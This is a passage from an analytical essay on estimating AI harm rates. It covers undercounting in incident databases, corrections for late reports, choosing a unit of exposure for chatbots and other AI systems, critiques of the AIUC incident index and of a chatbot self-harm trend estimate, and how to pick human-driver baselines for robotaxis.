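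Nobody seems to have published a capture–recapture estimate of AI harms. Mengesha and colleagues cite the method but don't use it. Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates from their child-related incidents and credited each one to a single database, so their totals don't show the overlap. Many specific harms would also have too few cases. Mengesha and colleagues found six individual US cases of chatbots and self-harm in the AIID for 2025 and three in AIM. The formula would give a total of 6 if all three AIM cases were among the six, 9 if two were, and 18 if only one was.

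Real overlap data are available for lists of AI systems, but not for lists of AI harms. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) matched national inventories of government AI with PSTW, a European collection. Its percentages imply that about 179 Norwegian systems are in the national inventory and 65 are in PSTW, with 48 in both, which gives an estimated total of 242. France has about 120 and 80, with 17 in both, for an estimated total of 565. We can't tell from the overlap whether the French lists are much less complete than the Norwegian ones or cover different kinds of system from each other.

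A third list helps somewhat, because three lists produce seven observable patterns, such as "on the first and third only", and an analyst can use these to estimate how strongly pairs of lists depend on each other. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses such patterns to estimate both hidden incidents and hidden deaths. Estimating both would also suit AI databases where one entry can have thousands of victims. But the eighth pattern, "on no list", is never observed, so estimating its size requires an assumption. If the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM all miss harms that never reach the press, combining them won't reveal those harms.

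Even aviation, which has far better records than AI does, can lack independent lists. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) contains 10,757 accidents and other occurrences that more than one authority recorded. It can't support an estimate of how many occurrences no authority recorded, because it includes the two worldwide compilations that could have served as independent lists.

### Multipliers from surveys and audits

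If a survey shows what share of victims report a harm, an analyst can estimate the total number of victims by dividing the number of reports by that share. The US Federal Trade Commission has cited research in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. At that rate, there are about 21 victims for every one who complains.

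Mengesha and colleagues try multiplying complaints about "pig butchering" by 20 to estimate the number of victims. In this scam, a fraudster befriends someone online and talks them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The FBI associates these scams with AI-generated media. Its complaint centre received about 42,000 complaints about them in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025, which would mean roughly 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

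These totals are uncertain. The 2025 complaints describe losses of $7.28 billion, or about $117,000 each. If victims who did not complain lost as much on average, the total would be nearly $150 billion in one year. It seems more likely that people who lose that much complain far more often than the average fraud victim, which would make the multiplier too high. On the other hand, the 4.8% includes complaints to any government body, and the share that reaches the FBI must be smaller, which would make the multiplier too low. The surveys also date from 2005 to 2017, before today's deepfakes.

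It also isn't clear which complaints involve AI. About 4,400 of the investment fraud complaints in 2025 mentioned AI. Multiplying that number by 20 gives about 88,000 victims, a fourteenth of the larger figure. Mengesha and colleagues don't treat either figure as reliable and leave the trend in deepfake investment scams unclassified.

Surveys that ask people directly about a rare harm tend to overestimate how common it is. Suppose a chatbot has harmed 0.1% of its users, and 1% of the others tick the wrong box or blame the chatbot for something it didn't do. About 1.1% will then report harm, eleven times the true share. Surveys therefore work better for common harms, such as receiving a deepfake scam call, than for rare ones.

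An audit inspects cases directly instead of asking people about them. Say a hospital network makes 100,000 AI-assisted diagnoses a year and its incident log lists 25 harmful errors. Reviewers check a random sample of 2,000 cases and find 10 harmful errors, which implies 500 in total. The log contains about 5% of them, so the hospital could multiply later log counts by 20. Because the sample contains only 10 errors, the 95% interval for the total runs from 240 to 920, and the multiplier could be from about 10 to 37.

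A random audit doesn't depend on newspapers or complaints, but the reviewers still have to recognise the harm. The multiplier applies only to similar errors, and only while reporting habits stay the same. If the hospital introduces an easier reporting form the next year, a multiplier of 20 will be too high. Random audits are impractical for very rare harms, since a harm that occurs once in a million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of 100,000.

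### Late reports

Recent months always look safer than they were, because some of their harms haven't been reported yet. The correction works much like the chain ladder that insurers use:

**corrected count = reports so far ÷ share of eventual reports expected by now**

Abraham and colleagues estimated that share from past gaps between incidents and reports in the AIID. For self-driving cars the average gap was 170 days, but most reports arrived much sooner and a few took years. They fitted a log-normal curve to the gaps, so the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve with a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59. The table shows what the curve implies for incidents of different ages.

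| Time since the incident | Share of eventual reports expected | Multiply the count by |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 48% | 2.1 |
| 45 days | 65% | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 82% | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 88% | 1.1 |
| 3 years | 95% | 1.06 |

Abraham and colleagues corrected only the latest six months of the self-driving data, although by their own curve 18% of reports arrive after six months. The correction also multiplies each month's count, so it can't change a count of zero, and 57% of the months in their series had no reports.

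Deepfake incidents since 2021 were reported much faster. The median delay was one day, and 97.7% of incidents had a report within four months. The researchers nevertheless allowed a correction of up to fivefold for the latest month. Most of a month's incidents are many days old when the month ends, so well over half of the reports should have arrived by then, and even a factor of 2 would be too high. A larger factor might make sense if it also covers the time between an article's publication and its entry in the database.

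The short delays may be misleading, because recent incidents can only show short delays. A deepfake from early 2025 that comes to light in 2028 has a three-year delay, but no dataset from 2025 can contain it. An analyst who learns the delay from recent incidents will therefore underestimate how many reports are still to come. In the same data, deepfakes from before 2019 often took several years to surface. Abraham and colleagues also excluded delays of more than five years as invalid, which removes the slowest reports. Their method assumes that delays stay the same over time, and they leave changing delays to future work.

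Delays differ so much between harms that one correction for all AI incidents would be misleading. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of 117 days between the start of a harm and its date in a database, among incidents where they knew both dates. A quarter of the gaps were 5 days or shorter, and another quarter were 485 days or longer. The gaps vary partly because some harms, such as those from a biased benefits system, continue for years before anyone exposes them.

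Correcting for late reports adds only those that will eventually arrive. Harms that nobody reports need a separate correction, and multiplying the two corrections combines their errors.

### Comparing complaints with other complaints

Drug regulators receive reports of suspected side effects but often don't know how many people took the drug. They look for drugs with an unusually large share of one kind of report, a method called disproportionality analysis. It would work in the same way for complaints about chatbots. Here is an invented example:

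| | Complaints about self-harm | All other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a = 40 | b = 160 |
| Chatbot B | c = 30 | d = 570 |

The reporting odds ratio compares the two rows:

**ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (a × d) ÷ (b × c)**

Here the ratio is (40 × 570) ÷ (160 × 30) = 4.75. Relative to its other complaints, chatbot A has almost five times as many self-harm complaints as chatbot B. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) = 0.26, which gives a 95% interval from 2.9 to 7.9. Drug-safety analysts typically investigate when the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least a few reports.

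The calculation doesn't need exposure because exposure cancels out. Twice as many conversations with chatbot A should double both a and b, leaving a ÷ b unchanged. If chatbot A's users are more inclined to complain, that cancels out too, as long as it raises both kinds of complaint by the same proportion.

But a high ratio doesn't mean a high rate. Suppose people held 40 million conversations with chatbot A and 10 million with chatbot B. Chatbot A then has 1 self-harm complaint per million conversations and chatbot B has 3. Chatbot A's ratio is high only because it gets few other complaints. If chatbot B's developer fixed a billing problem and its other complaints fell from 570 to 120, chatbot A's ratio would drop from 4.75 to 1 without any change in self-harm.

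Publicity can also create a high ratio. A widely reported lawsuit over a suicide would bring in more self-harm complaints about the chatbot in the suit, but not more complaints about its billing. Chance can create high ratios too. An analyst who compares 20 chatbots on 50 kinds of complaint calculates 1,000 ratios, and even if the chatbots were identical, about 25 ratios would have a 95% interval entirely above 1. A high ratio is a reason to read the complaints and ask the developer for its logs.

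Apparently no one has published a disproportionality analysis of complaints about AI systems. The FTC's complaint files seem a reasonable place to try one, since many complaints name the product and describe the problem. News databases are less suitable, because an editor's interest in one kind of story about one company would produce the same pattern in the data as a dangerous product.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

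An analyst can also report the full range of harm rates that the data allow, without assuming anything about the missing cases. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as partial identification. Suppose a hospital knows what happened to 8,000 of 10,000 patients, and 40 of those were harmed. If none of the other 2,000 were harmed, the harm rate is 0.4%. If all of them were, it is 20.4%. The drawback is that the range is always as wide as the share of patients whose outcomes are unknown, here 20 percentage points.

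*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) lists Manski's bounds among the methods that could test its risk model on incident databases. No published bounds for AI harms seem to exist yet. The outcomes of nearly all uses of AI are unknown, so the bounds are extremely wide unless the analyst adds assumptions.

In the earlier example, a complaint office receives 60 reports about 4 million conversations. We assume that every report is genuine and that a conversation can cause at most one harm.

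| What the analyst also assumes | Possible number of harms | Harms per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 to 4,000,000 | 15 to 1,000,000 |
| People report at least 1% of harms | 60 to 6,000 | 15 to 1,500 |
| People report between 5% and 50% of harms | 120 to 1,200 | 30 to 300 |
| People report exactly 30% of harms | 200 | 50 |

Each row gives a more useful answer than the one above it but requires a stronger assumption. Presenting all the rows lets readers stop at the last assumption they believe. The second row might be enough for a regulator whose limit is 2,000 harms per million, but a regulator whose limit is 100 would need better data.

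Under a rule from Mengesha and colleagues, the analyst publishes no estimate if experts can't agree or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. But publishing the wide range seems better when someone might otherwise read the lack of an estimate as a lack of harm.

### Whether a constant bias cancels out

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals because stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods using the same method. The arithmetic is right:

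**change in harms = change in reports ÷ change in reporting probability**

Complaint counts can show that harm is growing even if the reporting probability changes somewhat. Complaints about pig butchering rose by about half between 2024 and 2025. For the number of victims to have stayed flat, the share who complain would also have had to rise by about half, for example from 4.8% to 7.1%. That would be a big jump for a single year, so the number of victims probably grew.

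News databases are harder to correct because the probability that an incident is reported can change quickly and in step with events. When Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, its collisions in California's mandatory file fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, the average level of self-driving incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. That increase could easily be due to chance, but the AIID didn't show the fall. Abraham and colleagues attribute the difference to a burst of media coverage.

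*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures involving AI agents, has a similar weakness. Its largest block of records comes from one independent research site, and companies with well-developed disclosure programmes appear more often than others. Its records also depend on media attention, regulation and the tools researchers use to find failures, all of which change over time. The paper therefore warns against using its counts to estimate how often failures occur or how risky a company's products are.

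Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for attention by adding Google searches for "deepfake" to their model. When searches were one standard deviation higher, the expected number of recorded incidents was 88% higher, after allowing for the time trend and the availability of deepfake tools. The 95% interval runs from 15% lower to about four times as high, so the effect might not be real. People also search for deepfakes partly because a harmful one has just spread, as happened with fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024. Correcting for searches could therefore remove some real harm from the estimate along with the effect of publicity.

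It is better to measure how the reporting probability changes, using a harm that is almost completely recorded elsewhere. For example, matching the AIID's robotaxi entries to California's collision file, crash by crash, would show what share of the crashes the AIID recorded each year. If that share doubled, robotaxi entries would double even if the number of crashes stayed the same. The result might not apply to deepfakes or bad chatbot advice, which reach the AIID through different reporters and contributors, but it would show how much the reporting probability can change.

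## Measuring how much an AI system is used

Even a perfectly corrected count of harms must be divided by exposure to give a rate. For most AI systems, nobody has agreed on a unit of exposure or counted the units. The choice of unit matters because the same harms can give a rate that falls in one unit and rises in another.

### Why miles work for cars

A unit of exposure is good if doubling the number of units doubles the expected harms when nothing else changes. Miles come close to this for cars, since each mile driven is another chance to crash. A mile is also the same length for every company in every year, and cars record their miles whether or not they crash. Santoro considers autonomous vehicles the one area of AI that mostly avoids the denominator problem, because regulators can observe both the crashes and the driving.

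Even for cars, the national mileage has to be partly estimated. Mengesha and colleagues used NHTSA's data to count 537 crash reports for automated vehicles in the US in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They took mileage from an industry association's totals, which stop in May 2025, and extended them using Waymo's announced mileage. To do this, they needed Waymo's share of all driverless miles, which they estimated by averaging its share of the miles in the association's total (about 49%) and its share of the crash reports (68%). Their totals were 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the estimated crash rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

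The 2025 rate would have been about 4.4 with a share of 49%, a fall of 54%, and about 7.5 with a share of 68%, a fall of 21%. Part of the fall may be due to NHTSA raising its reporting threshold in June 2025.

The crashes counted must also have happened during the miles counted. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 incidents from the AIID by 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. But some of the incidents happened outside California, so the figure isn't really a rate for California or any other place.

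### Units for chatbots, hiring, medicine and deepfakes

Chatbot use has no standard unit comparable to the mile for driving. One conversation may be a request for a pancake recipe, while another may contain thousands of messages, as in some of the suicide cases that led to lawsuits. Safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, so a conversation of 1,000 messages may carry more than 100 times the risk of one with 10. In that case, harm isn't proportional to the number of conversations or messages.

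Hiring software shows the difference between how many organisations use a system and how much they use it. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, and that more than 90% of employers with such software rely on it for initial screening. To calculate a rate of discrimination, we would need the number of decisions the software influenced. Employers don't have to disclose that number and vendors don't report it.

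Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem with wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches. The best exposure figure they could find was the share of US cities whose police use the technology. It was 20% in a 2020 sample of 268 cities, and they extrapolated it to 25% for 2023 and 27% for 2024. Police searches on one commercial service doubled in about a year. Exposure therefore grew by 8% if measured in cities and perhaps by 100% if measured in searches. They did not classify the trend in wrongful arrests.

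For medical AI, Santoro compares three units for measuring use. The smallest is a single output of the model, such as a risk score, whether or not anyone looks at it. The next is a clinical decision in which a doctor responds to the AI's recommendation, and the largest is a patient's whole encounter with a hospital where an AI was active in any way. A single hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs. If a hospital installs a second AI tool that runs in the background and doubles the number of outputs, the number of harmed patients per output halves, although patients are no safer.

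Decisions seem the best of the three because they are where the AI can change a patient's care. Most electronic health records don't mark which decisions involved an AI, but better logging could fix that. Counting decisions would still miss some harms, such as a tumour the software failed to flag, unless the hospital also logged the cases where the AI raised no alarm.

Deepfake use is harder to measure. The unit could be the number of fake files made, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which a fake could do damage, but nobody keeps a count of any of these. For frauds and cyberattacks, the natural unit is the number of attempts, but attackers don't report their attempts and victims often don't notice the failed ones. In Verizon's data on large financial firms, 87% of recorded security incidents in one year and 96% in the next were confirmed data breaches. Attackers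 surely don't succeed that often. As Mengesha and colleagues suggest, firms probably deal with most failed attacks internally, so these never reach the data.

| Unit | When it is useful | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Estimating one person's risk over a week or a year | Treats a person who asks one question like a person who chats all day |
| Conversations | Comparing versions of a chatbot | Length and risk vary enormously |
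| Tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes | Measuring the amount of computation | A model that reasons at length uses far more of them for the same answer |
| Decisions | Hiring, lending and medicine | Few organisations log which decisions involved AI |
| Patient encounters | Rough estimates from existing hospital records | Counts encounters in which the AI played a trivial part |
| Hours of agent work | AI agents that act for long periods unaided | A faster agent does more in an hour, so the rate per hour rises even if each task is as safe as before |

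An invented data set shows how much the unit of use matters. A company runs an assistant that can chat and do tasks on its own. We assume the company knows of every harm and that there are 200 in the first year and 400 in the second.

| Unit | First year | Second year | Harms per unit, first year | Harms per unit, second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 15 million | 20 per million | 26.7 per million | +33% |
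| Conversations | 1 billion | 2 billion | 200 per billion | 200 per billion | none |
| Hours of agent work | 2 million | 5 million | 100 per million | 80 per million | −20% |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 200 per trillion | 40 per trillion | −80% |

All four calculations are correct. Harms doubled, so the rate rises in any unit that grew less than twofold and falls in any unit that grew more. The company could advertise an 80% improvement and a critic could report a 33% deterioration. The first two rows fit together through a simple equation:

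**harms per user = conversations per user × harms per conversation**

Conversations per user rose from 100 to 133 while harms per conversation stayed the same, so the average user faces a greater risk over a year. A parent deciding whether to let a child use the assistant may want the rate per user, while an engineer checking whether an update helped needs the rate per conversation or per task.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, based on a sample of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026. If harm per message stayed constant, their daily risk of harm would also grow by 50%.

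A change in who uses the system can also lower the rate. Suppose a chatbot harms 50 in every million teenage users and 5 in every million adults. With 1 million teenagers and 9 million adults, there are 95 harms, or 9.5 per million users. If another 10 million adults join, there are 145 harms among 20 million users, or 7.3 per million. The overall rate falls by almost a quarter, but neither group is safer. Santoro similarly argues that, in medicine, exposure needs to be broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an average can hide a group that is doing badly.

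### The AIUC index

The broadest attempt to divide AI incidents by AI use comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the firm that Trout works for. It wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. No single source has both numbers, so for their July 2026 report Trout and colleagues built one index of incidents and another of usage, each covering 2023 to 2025. The basic method is to divide each data series by its own value in 2023 and then take the average:

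**index in a given year = average of (series in that year ÷ same series in 2023)**

The incident index combines four series:

- incidents in the AIID that involve generative or advanced general-purpose AI
- OpenAI's figures for notices it received under EU law, content it moderated on its own initiative, and reports it made to the US centre for missing and exploited children
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and for reports to the same centre
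- lawsuits over generative AI, of which there were 173 in the three years

The usage index has five series: Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, messages sent to ChatGPT per day, tokens produced by all providers, and companies' spending on access to AI models. Spending has double weight to balance the other four series, which mostly reflect consumer use.

By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.26 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by 80.4%. Trout and colleagues read this as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable per use, but say three yearly data points are too few for a firm conclusion.

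Trout and colleagues also recalculated the ratio with some series left out. It ended between 11.2% and 30.9% when they removed one series at a time, and it fell in 35 of 36 combinations when they removed two. It rose sharply in the other combination, which left only the OpenAI and Anthropic figures in the incident index. The researchers attribute this rise partly to missing data for 2023, which is reasonable because the incident index in that case ended at 145.8 times its starting value.

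The missing data may affect the other results too. Without the AIID, the incident index rises from 3.77 to 5.94, but removing one of four positive numbers can raise their average by at most a third, which here would be to 5.03. Similarly, the usage index rises from 19.26 to 33.58 without ChatGPT's weekly users, but removing that series should raise it to about 24 at most. The published figures must therefore involve some step beyond a simple average, probably in how AIUC handled series with no value for 2023. The direction of the result is probably still right, but the exact 19.6% is hard to rely on.

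Leaving out some of the series also can't reveal a bias that most of them share. Under the reports identity, the ratio would still be 19.6% if the true harm rate had stayed the same and the probability of recording an incident had fallen about fivefold.

A fall of that size is plausible for at least part of the index. The number of incidents in the AIID roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025. Newspapers and volunteer editors can't cover 19 times as many incidents when people use AI 19 times as much, and a chatbot's invented answer is no longer very newsworthy. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater public attention. Some harms from 2025 also won't lead to a lawsuit until 2026 or later.

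The company figures could be biased in the opposite direction. A developer that invests in detection will find more violations, so its count can grow while its product gets safer. These figures also include harm that the company prevented, such as by banning an account. Trout and colleagues argue that this inflates the incident index and makes their result conservative. But each series is divided by its starting value, so a constant share of prevented harms cancels out, and the result is conservative only if that share has grown.

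The usage series measure different things, so the ratio of incidents to usage depends heavily on which one we choose. AIID incidents per dollar of company spending fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level, because spending grew 25-fold. ChatGPT's weekly users grew only about sixfold over roughly the same period, so incidents per user fell to about 36% of their 2023 level. Models that reason at length inflate token counts, as does Google's practice of adding AI to ordinary searches, which few people would think of as using an AI system.

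Only one comparison takes incidents and usage from the same company. OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation to messages fell to 87.5% of its 2024 level. At a steady rate of decline, the full index would have fallen to about 44% in one year. Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection at OpenAI could explain the gap, but outsiders can't check how much detection improved. AIUC excluded a large batch of shared links that OpenAI removed in 2024 after ending a feature. These removals made up more than 80% of that year's own-initiative moderation, so including them would have made moderation appear to grow far less. Excluding them seems right, since they reflect a change in policy rather than a rise in abuse.

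AIUC sells AI insurance, and evidence that the technology is maturing supports its argument that insurers can cover AI at a profit. But it published its method and a long list of weaknesses, which makes this criticism possible. Usage has almost certainly grown faster than recorded incidents, but the index is much weaker evidence that harm per use fell, and it can't support a figure of 80%.

### Chatbots and self-harm

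Mengesha and colleagues avoid mixing different harms by starting from a narrowly defined question. It specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. Their main example is the estimate for chatbots and self-harm. They put each trend into one of four classes:

| | Harm per use is falling | Harm per use is rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure is growing** | Mitigating | Escalating |
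| **Exposure is shrinking** | Receding | Concentrating |

A trend that is too uncertain or too flat is labelled "unclassifiable". In the self-harm estimate, relevant conversations rose from 4 to 12 million, while those with an undesired response rose from 2.4 to 4 million. The share with an undesired response therefore fell from 60% to 33%, so the trend is labelled "Mitigating". That label is a little too reassuring, because the number of conversations with an undesired response grew by two thirds. It also implies that safeguards caused the fall in the share, which the calculation doesn't test.

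Both series depend on an estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI called the estimate initial and warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can shift the result. It also warned that it accepts some false alarms in detection in order to catch more real cases.

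Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of Americans using any chatbot each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They calculated exposure as a constant 0.15% of these users, so its apparent tripling comes entirely from growth in users. The calculation also counts user-weeks rather than conversations. About 77,000 people who had the kind of conversation being measured every week of 2024 would account for all 4 million user-weeks.

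They estimated the number of undesired responses by multiplying exposure by the share of responses that failed OpenAI's tests. They put this share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI replaced its models. The 0.15% used to estimate exposure cancels out when we divide undesired responses by exposure. If the true figure were 0.3%, both numbers would double and the rate would still fall from 60% to 33%. The rate is therefore an average of OpenAI's test results, weighted by the number of users each month.

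For those tests, OpenAI chose difficult conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and it states that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. The real share of bad responses in 2024 was probably well below 60%, in which case the 2.4 million is too high.

OpenAI's other results suggest a smaller improvement. Clinicians who reviewed 630 responses to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, an older model. The shares that Mengesha and colleagues used imply a drop of 87%, from 60% to 8%. A 52% drop would instead lower the share from 60% to about 29%, which would put the average for 2025 above 40% rather than at 33%. OpenAI also estimates that the October update reduced bad responses in real traffic by 65% compared with the August model. This estimate is better evidence because it comes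 from actual use, although OpenAI measured it with its own systems and its own definition of a good response.

The classification gives a weight of 58.6% to "Mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "Escalating". To calculate these weights, Mengesha and colleagues guessed how far off each estimate might be. They allowed a factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, so the true number of bad conversations in 2025 would probably lie between 2 and 8 million. They then drew random values within these ranges and compared the two years.

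The 58.6% weight on "Mitigating" is more cautious than the plain share of simulations in which the rate fell. With these inputs, the rate falls by more than about 5% in roughly 82% of simulations and rises by more than 5% in about 14%. The method subtracts the second share from the first, which leaves 68%, and divides this between "Mitigating" and "Escalating" in proportion to how often each occurred. The remainder goes to "unclassifiable".

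However, the guessed factors largely determine the weights. If the factor for harm were 3 instead of 2, the weight for "Mitigating" would drop to about 39% and "unclassifiable" would become the largest class at 49%. The simulation also treats the errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, although the researchers calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users affects both and mostly cancels out of the rate. An error in OpenAI's test results matters more because it doesn't cancel.

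ChatGPT's figures may also not apply to other chatbots. ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, so the estimate increasingly depends on products that its data doesn't cover. Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and are popular with teenagers, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users. Most of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, so the average could fall even if the trend is different among the people most at risk.

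The rate measures how chatbots behave and doesn't count injuries or deaths. Users may be unharmed by a bad response or hurt after a good one. Knowing that exposure probably tripled is still useful, because otherwise a rise in reported suicides linked to chatbots would look like proof that the chatbots had become more dangerous.

### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Abraham and colleagues had no company figures to work with for deepfakes, since anyone can make one on a private computer. They measured the supply of tools instead. Programmers share software on a website called GitHub, where users can mark a project with a star, which works like a public bookmark. The researchers added up the stars of eight popular deepfake projects and reduced the weight of old stars by half every 24 months, because old tools fall out of use:

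**tool index = sum of (new stars in each month × 0.5^(months since then ÷ 24))**

They used this index as the measure of exposure in a statistical model of deepfake incidents in the AIID. The model also included Google searches for "deepfake" and a trend over time. They then checked whether each month had more incidents than the model predicted.

Incidents reached a record 13.2 a month between February and September 2025, but the score for this period was close to the long-run average. In the previous two years, there were only 6.7 incidents a month, but the score was much higher. Abraham and colleagues explain that the number of stars had grown substantially, so incidents per available tool had returned to their usual level. They leave open whether the risk became normal or the index just grew faster than the incidents.

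The problem with this explanation is that the score compares incidents with the model's prediction, which already includes an upward-curving trend. A score near the average means that incidents were about as frequent as the model predicted from that trend and the other factors. The rate per tool could still have been far above its earlier level, and it probably was. The researchers rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so exposure can't grow more than tenfold, but recorded incidents grew about 66-fold, from 0.2 a month before mid-2020 to 13.2. Incidents per unit of the index must therefore have risen more than fivefold.

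Even this rise may not be real, because stars are a weak proxy for use. A person can star a project without ever running it, or make many deepfakes without a GitHub account. The index also leaves out commercial apps and websites, which are much easier for most people to use. If these services grew faster than the eight projects, the index underestimates the growth in exposure, and the estimated rise in the rate is too large. Abraham and colleagues tried half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months and found a lasting increase in incidents from late 2021 or early 2022 each time. The result therefore doesn't depend on how quickly older stars are discounted, but this test doesn't establish that stars track the number of deepfakes.

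### Who holds the usage data

Chatbot developers have most of the numbers that these studies had to guess, because their systems record each message, the model that answered it, and usually the account that sent it. The developers have mainly published the number of users, the figure that interests investors and advertisers. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and passed 1 billion by the end of July, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December it had more than 1.2 billion, including over 100 million who pay, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

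Message counts come out less often. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a marketing company's guide, gives 2.5 billion a day as the latest official figure. At that volume, another of OpenAI's percentages shows how different two units can look. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, which would be about 1.25 million messages a day, or almost 9 million a week. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the 0.15% comes to about 1.8 million people a week. (The message figure also covers implicit signs, so the two don't measure exactly the same thing.)

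OpenAI has also published data on what people use ChatGPT for. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes a study by the company and a Harvard economist of 1.58 million messages sampled from more than 1.1 million conversations. About 28% of use was for guidance. If that share applies to all messages, people send ChatGPT roughly 700 million messages a day seeking guidance, which could be a rough denominator for the rate of harm from bad advice. The newer *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* breaks down messages by type and country for the second quarter of 2026. It gives shares rather than totals, so an analyst still needs a current message count to estimate the number of messages in each category.

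These figures don't show how many conversations carried a particular risk. An analyst studying bad medical advice would want the number of conversations about symptoms or drugs, by age group and model version. The version matters because exposure to a replaced model may reveal little about the current one. OpenAI's 0.15% is one of the few published figures of this kind, and the company doesn't promise that later measurements will be comparable.

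Developers don't always have complete information about how their systems are used. When a business runs an AI agent through a developer's servers, the developer can count the tokens, but the business knows what the task was and whether the agent damaged anything. Hospitals, employers and police forces likewise hold any records of how they used AI in their decisions. Nobody knows the total use of models and deepfake tools that people download and run themselves. Download counts don't measure it, because one copy may sit unused while another produces thousands of fake images.

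## Choosing whom to compare the AI with

Up to June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. To tell whether the cars make its streets safer, a city also needs a baseline, which is the rate at which other drivers would have had injury crashes over the same miles. Several groups of drivers could provide it. Finding a baseline is harder for chatbots, because nobody knows what would have happened to their users without the product.

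### Which human drivers

National averages are easy to find but usually a poor choice. Waymo (2023) put the human injury crash rate in San Francisco at 5.55 per million miles, about three times the national average. A robotaxi that drove as well as human drivers there would therefore look about three times as dangerous as the average American driver.

National figures also make it easy to mix up units. According to Waymo, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so only the second figure is comparable.

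Abraham and colleagues compared their 1.67 AIID incidents per million autonomous miles with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The 2.1 figure appears to count crashes rather than the vehicles involved, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. Abraham and colleagues warn that the AIID also includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police.

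It is better to compare the AI with people driving in the same places. An analyst can divide a city into small areas and weight the human crash rate in each by the AI's driving there:

**matched human rate = sum over all areas of (share of the AI's miles in the area × human rate in the area)**

Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi does 70% of its driving downtown, the matched human rate, which uses the robotaxi's mix of miles, is 4.8. A robotaxi with 3.5 injury crashes per million miles is therefore worse than the human average but better than the matched rate.

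Newer cars with driver assistance are a stricter baseline, though using them barely changed the Swiss Re claims results (reductions of 86% and 90%, instead of 88% and 92%). Sober and attentive drivers would be stricter still, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober. If, for example, drunk drivers covered 1% of the miles and accounted for 10% of the cars in injury crashes, the rate for everyone else would be 0.90 ÷ 0.99 = 91% of the average, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 80%. Even if excluding the worst tenth of the miles removed half of the crashes, the reduction would still be 68%.

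Waymo also compares its software with a simulated driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. According to Waymo (2022), this model reacts quickly to a sudden surprise and more slowly to a danger that develops gradually. It only works in simulations, so it can't supply a crash rate. The safety researcher Phil Koopman prefers a "careful and competent" driver who adjusts to the situation, according to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*. US investigators are examining a crash, for example, in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. A model of reaction times can show whether an attentive driver would have braked in time. Judging the car by Koopman's standard also means considering whether a careful driver would have already slowed down because children were nearby.

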